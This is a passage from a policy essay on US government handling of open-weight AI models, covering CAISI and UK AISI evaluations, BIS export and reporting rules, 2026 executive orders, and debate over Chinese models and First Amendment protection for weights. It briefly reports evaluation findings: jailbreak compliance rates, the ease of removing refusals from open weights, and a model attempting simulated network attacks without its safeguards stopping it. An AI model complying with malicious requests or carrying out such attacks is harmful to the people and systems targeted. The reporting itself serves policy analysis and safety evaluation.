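The NTIA had expected help from the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In June 2025 Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, re-established the institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to NIST. CAISI began publishing tests of open models, but it did so under instructions from Trump's AI Action Plan to evaluate leading Chinese systems.

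Its first major comparison, summarised in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (2025), tested three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek against four American ones. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software engineering and cyber tasks. When testers used a common jailbreak, a trick for getting round refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. These figures can help a business choose a supplier, but they are little help in judging marginal risk, because anyone who has a model's weights can remove its refusals without a jailbreak.

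In December, CAISI (2025) judged that Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, was the most capable Chinese model at its release. It improved on earlier open models but still trailed leading American models. A month after release, it had less than 5% as many downloads as OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss had a month after its own release.

CAISI came closest to measuring the runway in its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. It borrowed a method from educational testing that treats models as students and tasks as exam questions:

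probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(capability − difficulty))

CAISI (2026) placed 35 models on one capability scale by fitting a formula to their results on 16 benchmarks. In this formula, a model has an even chance of solving a task when its capability equals the task's difficulty. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored close to OpenAI's GPT-5, which was about eight months older. The estimated lag depended on the choice of benchmarks, and was only about two months on those that DeepSeek had chosen to report.

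Two months later the gap looked smaller. The Chinese company Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) matched its overall ability to that of an American model from December 2025, six months earlier, and its cyber skills to those of a model from February, four months earlier. These are rough estimates, and part of the change may come from the mix of tests. But Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, reported that Britain's AI Security Institute had tested the same two open models on hacking tasks and simulated networks and also found that the cyber gap had shrunk in 2026. A four-month gap would be less than half the time Biden gave the NTIA for its study.

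UK AISI and CAISI tested a later Moonshot model, Kimi K3, before its weights were public, much as the NTIA had recommended. They published their results on 23 July, four days before the planned release date. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that the model completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. The network had no active defenders, so this was easier than attacking a well-protected company. The model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. Moonshot later released the weights anyway, as TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reported.

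The US government had therefore built part of the monitoring, although CAISI's main comparison was between China and the United States rather than between open and closed models. The two comparisons largely coincide while the best Chinese models are open and the best American ones are closed, but CAISI's version gives less attention to American open models. By November 2026 the centre had been renamed again, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* listed testing for cyber, biological and chemical dangers among its duties, but not setting a risk threshold at which the government would consider restricting weights. It is unclear whether any other agency has set one.

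The centre also had trouble keeping its leaders. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, complained to Lutnick in August that one head had lasted four days and the next three months. He also cited press reports that officials had blocked the centre from publishing some assessments. The government also lacked a clear picture of who was using open models, which the NTIA had suggested tracking. In a joint report published in November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models were widely used across the American economy and that much of this use was hard to track.

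The centre was still working on basic methods that December. NIST was inviting comments until February 2027 on draft guidance for measuring "uplift", the extra help a model gives someone attempting a task.

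## What later federal policy did to open models

The NTIA could only give advice, so open developers still had to watch the officials who could make binding rules. In Biden's last months, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a reporting rule and issued an export rule. Neither stopped anyone from publishing or downloading weights. Trump revoked the order, dropped the export rule and declared support for open models. But in July 2026 some of his officials were looking for ways to keep American companies from using Chinese ones.

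### Quarterly reports

BIS began collecting information before it had a formal rule. On 26 January 2024 it sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning dual-use foundation models. In September it proposed collecting this information regularly. Its notice in the Federal Register (2024) does not mention open weights.

Under the proposal, anyone in the United States who carried out a training run of more than 10^26 operations, or planned one within six months, would have to email BIS every quarter. BIS would then send questions on the subjects listed in the order, and the developer would have 30 days to answer. Owners of very large computing clusters would also have to report, but nobody would need BIS's approval to release a model.

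The order required companies to report on their models, which arguably left out universities and volunteer groups. BIS proposed to include them by defining a company as any organised group of people, such as an academic institution. Under its proposal, only the size of a training run would have determined whether a developer had to send BIS a first email. This would have helped open developers, who would no longer have had to work out whether strangers could "easily" turn their model into a dangerous one.

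BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, all of them "well-resourced technology companies". It estimated that the paperwork would take 5,000 hours a year in total. For 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or eight weeks of one employee's time, which would not have put a startup out of business. Critics had worried that Commerce would lower the threshold, but BIS suggested that future updates might limit how many more companies had to report. For biology models, where the burden on small developers was a more serious concern, BIS planned a separate survey at the lower threshold of 10^23.

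BIS took comments until 11 October 2024. It had not issued a final rule when Trump revoked the order the following January.

### An exemption for published weights

On 13 January 2025, a week before Biden left office, BIS introduced the first US export controls on AI models. Press reports had anticipated something like this in 2023. Such controls could have ended open release altogether, but the official summary, reproduced in FR Tracker's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), limits the new control to "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models".

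*The Parting Blow*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, explains how the exemption worked. US export regulations do not apply to already published technology, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) kept to that principle for model weights. A company would need a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with 10^26 or more operations. BIS would normally grant licences for 18 friendly destinations, such as Britain and Japan, and refuse them for anywhere else.

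BIS also had to decide what to do about closed models that were weaker than the best open ones, and about models that somebody had built by training an open model further. It tied both answers to P, the number of operations that had gone into the most advanced published model:

threshold for controlling closed models = the larger of 10^26 and P

further training allowed on an open model = the larger of 2.5 × 10^25 and 0.25 × P

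The first row of the table uses the figure for Llama 3.1 405B, probably the largest open model by training computation at the time. The other rows are hypothetical.

| Most advanced published model (P) | Control on closed models starts at | Further training allowed on an open model |
|---|---|---|
| 3.8 × 10^25 | 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| 10^26 | 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| 4 × 10^26 | 4 × 10^26 | 10^26 |
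| 10^27 | 10^27 | 2.5 × 10^26 |

If Meta had published a model trained with 4 × 10^26 operations, the control would no longer have applied to any closed model trained with fewer. BIS worked around open release, since there is little point in restricting a closed model when anyone can download a bigger one. A company that trained an open model beyond the limit could need a licence to export the new version, unless the company published it.

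Officials could still have changed their minds. According to a legal summary on Mondaq, BIS had left open models out because of the government's "present assessment" of their risks and benefits. The NTIA had reached a similar conclusion six months earlier. To control open weights later, BIS would have had to make an exception to its general rule on published technology.

On 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to comply, BIS announced that it was rescinding the AI diffusion rule and told its enforcement staff to ignore it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). BIS also promised a replacement.

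### Trump's orders

Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office. This changed very little for open developers, because the order had not restricted them and probably none of them had trained a general model large enough to meet its reporting threshold.

The White House went further in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. It left the choice between open and closed release to the developer and said the government should create a supportive environment for open models. The White House valued these models partly as a way to spread American technology abroad. The plan also gave the NTIA the new job of helping small and medium-sized businesses adopt open models.

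By 2026 the administration was more worried about what new models could do, especially in hacking. On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asked developers to let the government examine certain advanced models for up to 30 days before giving other trusted partners access, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) described the scheme as voluntary and short of formal licensing, and explained that officials would choose the models with a classified test of their cyber abilities. The order did not define which models it covered, so an open model could in principle have qualified.

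In August the White House showed AI companies a framework for these tests. Three people familiar with the framework said it would not apply to open-weight models, Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. Xinhua, China's state news agency, added in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) that only closed American models with the most advanced cyber abilities would go to the government, but that officials might later review open models if those models made a breakthrough.

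This exemption is less certain than the one in the 2025 export rule, because it rests on anonymous accounts of a document that few people have seen. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) noted that the White House had no plans to publish the framework. It was still unpublished in October, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed the choice of models among the things outsiders did not know. Conner also called the framework a "de facto" licensing system, which is far from voluntary.

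The exemption also makes little sense on safety grounds, because nobody can undo an open release if later tests go badly. An article in Tech Policy Press argued that banning open models would be a terrible idea, but that this did not justify exempting them from rules on reducing risk. The best defence of the White House's choice is that open models still trailed the leading closed ones, as Dahlkamp and colleagues noted, so testing the closed models could provide the early warning the NTIA had wanted.

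The federal limits on access to new models in 2026 fell on closed ones. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Xinhua reported that people familiar with the August framework expected models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to go through the government's review.

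### The dispute over Chinese models

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 revived talk of a ban in July 2026. On 20 July Axios reported that the administration was considering ways to make it harder for American companies to use Chinese models. ChinaTechNews's *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) summarised the options as regulatory pressure, limits on government purchasing and cybersecurity warnings. Together these could drive Chinese models out of American business without an outright ban. In 2025 the Commerce Department had also considered adding several Chinese AI laboratories to its Entity List, a trade blacklist.

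Officials complained that American firms would come to depend on Chinese technology and that Chinese developers had copied American models through distillation, or training one model on the output of another. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that the government could sanction Chinese companies if it found that they had stolen intellectual property in this way.

On 24 July much of the American AI industry objected in an open letter that the chipmaker Nvidia organised. Sharma (2026) reports in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 others backed it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did not sign at first. Masnick (2026) writes in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* that coverage soon focused on their absence, and that OpenAI and Google signed within days.

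Anthropic did not sign, although it said it opposed a ban on open weights. Masnick was unconvinced and accused the company of wanting to ban everything that makes such models good. Anthropic had never released an open-weight model, and cheap Chinese ones compete with its products. But Nvidia also had a commercial interest, because everyone who runs an open model needs chips.

The signatories were defending open weights in general, while the officials had been talking about Chinese companies. American developers still had a direct stake in the outcome, because many build on Chinese models. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, based its Composer 2 model on a version of the Chinese model Kimi. In October, the three most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese.

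The administration had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List by mid-October, according to the newsletter article *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). Zhou described a narrower response of technical defences against distillation, procurement bans and support for American open models. Despite the purchasing limits, Reuters found in September that a federal website was using an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations.

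In November Reuters reported a milder idea, in a story AsiaOne published as *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). The Treasury and the White House science office had discussed requiring US companies to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. Airbnb, for example, would have to disclose that Alibaba's Qwen helps power its customer service. Officials hoped the publicity would discourage companies from using Chinese models, without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. Reuters could not tell whether the plan was gaining support.

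Republicans in Congress wanted more. In the foreword to the House Homeland Security Committee's joint report of 20 November, the chairmen compared Chinese models to Huawei and ZTE network equipment, which small American carriers kept buying after a 2012 warning because it was cheap and worked. Removing it later cost taxpayers billions of dollars. The comparison works well for dependence but less well for security, because a company can run a downloaded model on its own machines without sending data to China. Airbnb said it used Chinese models only through approved providers in the United States. John Moolenaar, one of the chairmen, replied that risks remain even then. The report warned that ordinary tests may miss differences in how these models behave.

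The committee titled its first group of recommendations "Build the American Alternative". It found that the United States had no open-weight model that could compete on price and performance. This helps explain why a ban was unattractive, since American companies would have lost a cheap product with nothing comparable to replace it.

In early December 2026, federal law still allowed private companies and individuals to download and run Chinese open-weight models. The disclosure plan was still a proposal.

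### Banning files that people already have

Commerce could shut off Claude Mythos 5 with one letter because Anthropic ran the model on its own servers. Nobody could shut off Kimi K3 that way, since not even Moonshot could delete other people's copies. Khawam argued that export controls can still reduce the risks of open models, but only at the right "chokepoints". Before release, the obvious chokepoint is the developer. After release, the remaining ones are the companies that host weights or rent out the computers needed to run the largest models.

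A ban on models such as Qwen would work much better against companies than against criminals. Airbnb has lawyers, auditors and customers to answer to, and would probably stop using Qwen as soon as it became illegal, while a criminal who wanted help with hacking would keep their copy of the model. A ban could therefore do a lot to reduce American businesses' dependence on China, which worries some supporters of limits, but very little to prevent the misuse that led safety advocates to ask for limits in 2023.

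The Entity List is also poorly suited to keeping Americans from using a Chinese company's open models. ChinaTechNews described a listing as blocking American access to a company's technology without a licence, but the list mainly governs what people may send to a listed company. Someone who downloads a public file from Moonshot sends it nothing of value. A listing might still deter companies from doing business with Moonshot, and perhaps from using its models.

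Officials would then have to decide when a modified Chinese model no longer counts as Chinese. Thomson Reuters uses a version of Qwen that it says it has "substantially retrained", and the same question applies to Composer 2. BIS drew a similar line in its 2025 export rule by setting a limit on further training, but inspectors cannot tell from a finished model how much training it has had, so they would have to rely on the developer's records.

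Restricting American open models would be easier, because their developers are within reach of American courts, but it might be self-defeating. An article in Just Security, a site on national security law, argued that export controls would make developers check the identity of everyone who wanted a model, which would destroy open access while doing little about misuse at home. Another Just Security article, from August 2026, warned that shutting down American open-weight work would probably not slow China, and would push governments, universities and startups in other countries towards Chinese models. Both arguments would be weaker if Chinese developers stopped releasing good models, because an American restriction would then have more effect.

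### Whether weights are speech

Any ban on publishing weights would probably end up in court, and it is unclear who would win. Some courts have treated source code as speech that the First Amendment protects. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considered it unsettled whether that protection extends to weights.

The closest precedent is the case of Daniel Bernstein, who wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle. The government treated it as an export that needed a licence. An appeals panel ruled that the source code was expressive enough to count as protected speech. After the court withdrew that opinion, the government settled and let Bernstein post his code. According to an essay in Lawfare, an online journal of national security law, the opinion has remained influential even though it has no legal force.

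The court ruling on Snuffle, an encryption program, may not help open-weight developers much. The judges did not say how useful a program must be before its function outweighs its expression. Unlike Snuffle's source code, weights are produced by an automated process, and people want them almost entirely for what they do. But researchers do learn from studying weights, and a developer can argue that publishing them is part of publishing the research.

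The NTIA had listed licensing model weights before release among the government's possible future responses. Vagle advised building First Amendment protections into any such scheme without waiting for the courts to decide. For speech, these protections usually mean clear grounds for refusal, quick decisions and a right to go before a judge, where the government must justify its refusal. Officials could still refuse a licence under such a scheme, but they would need evidence of danger that could stand up in court.
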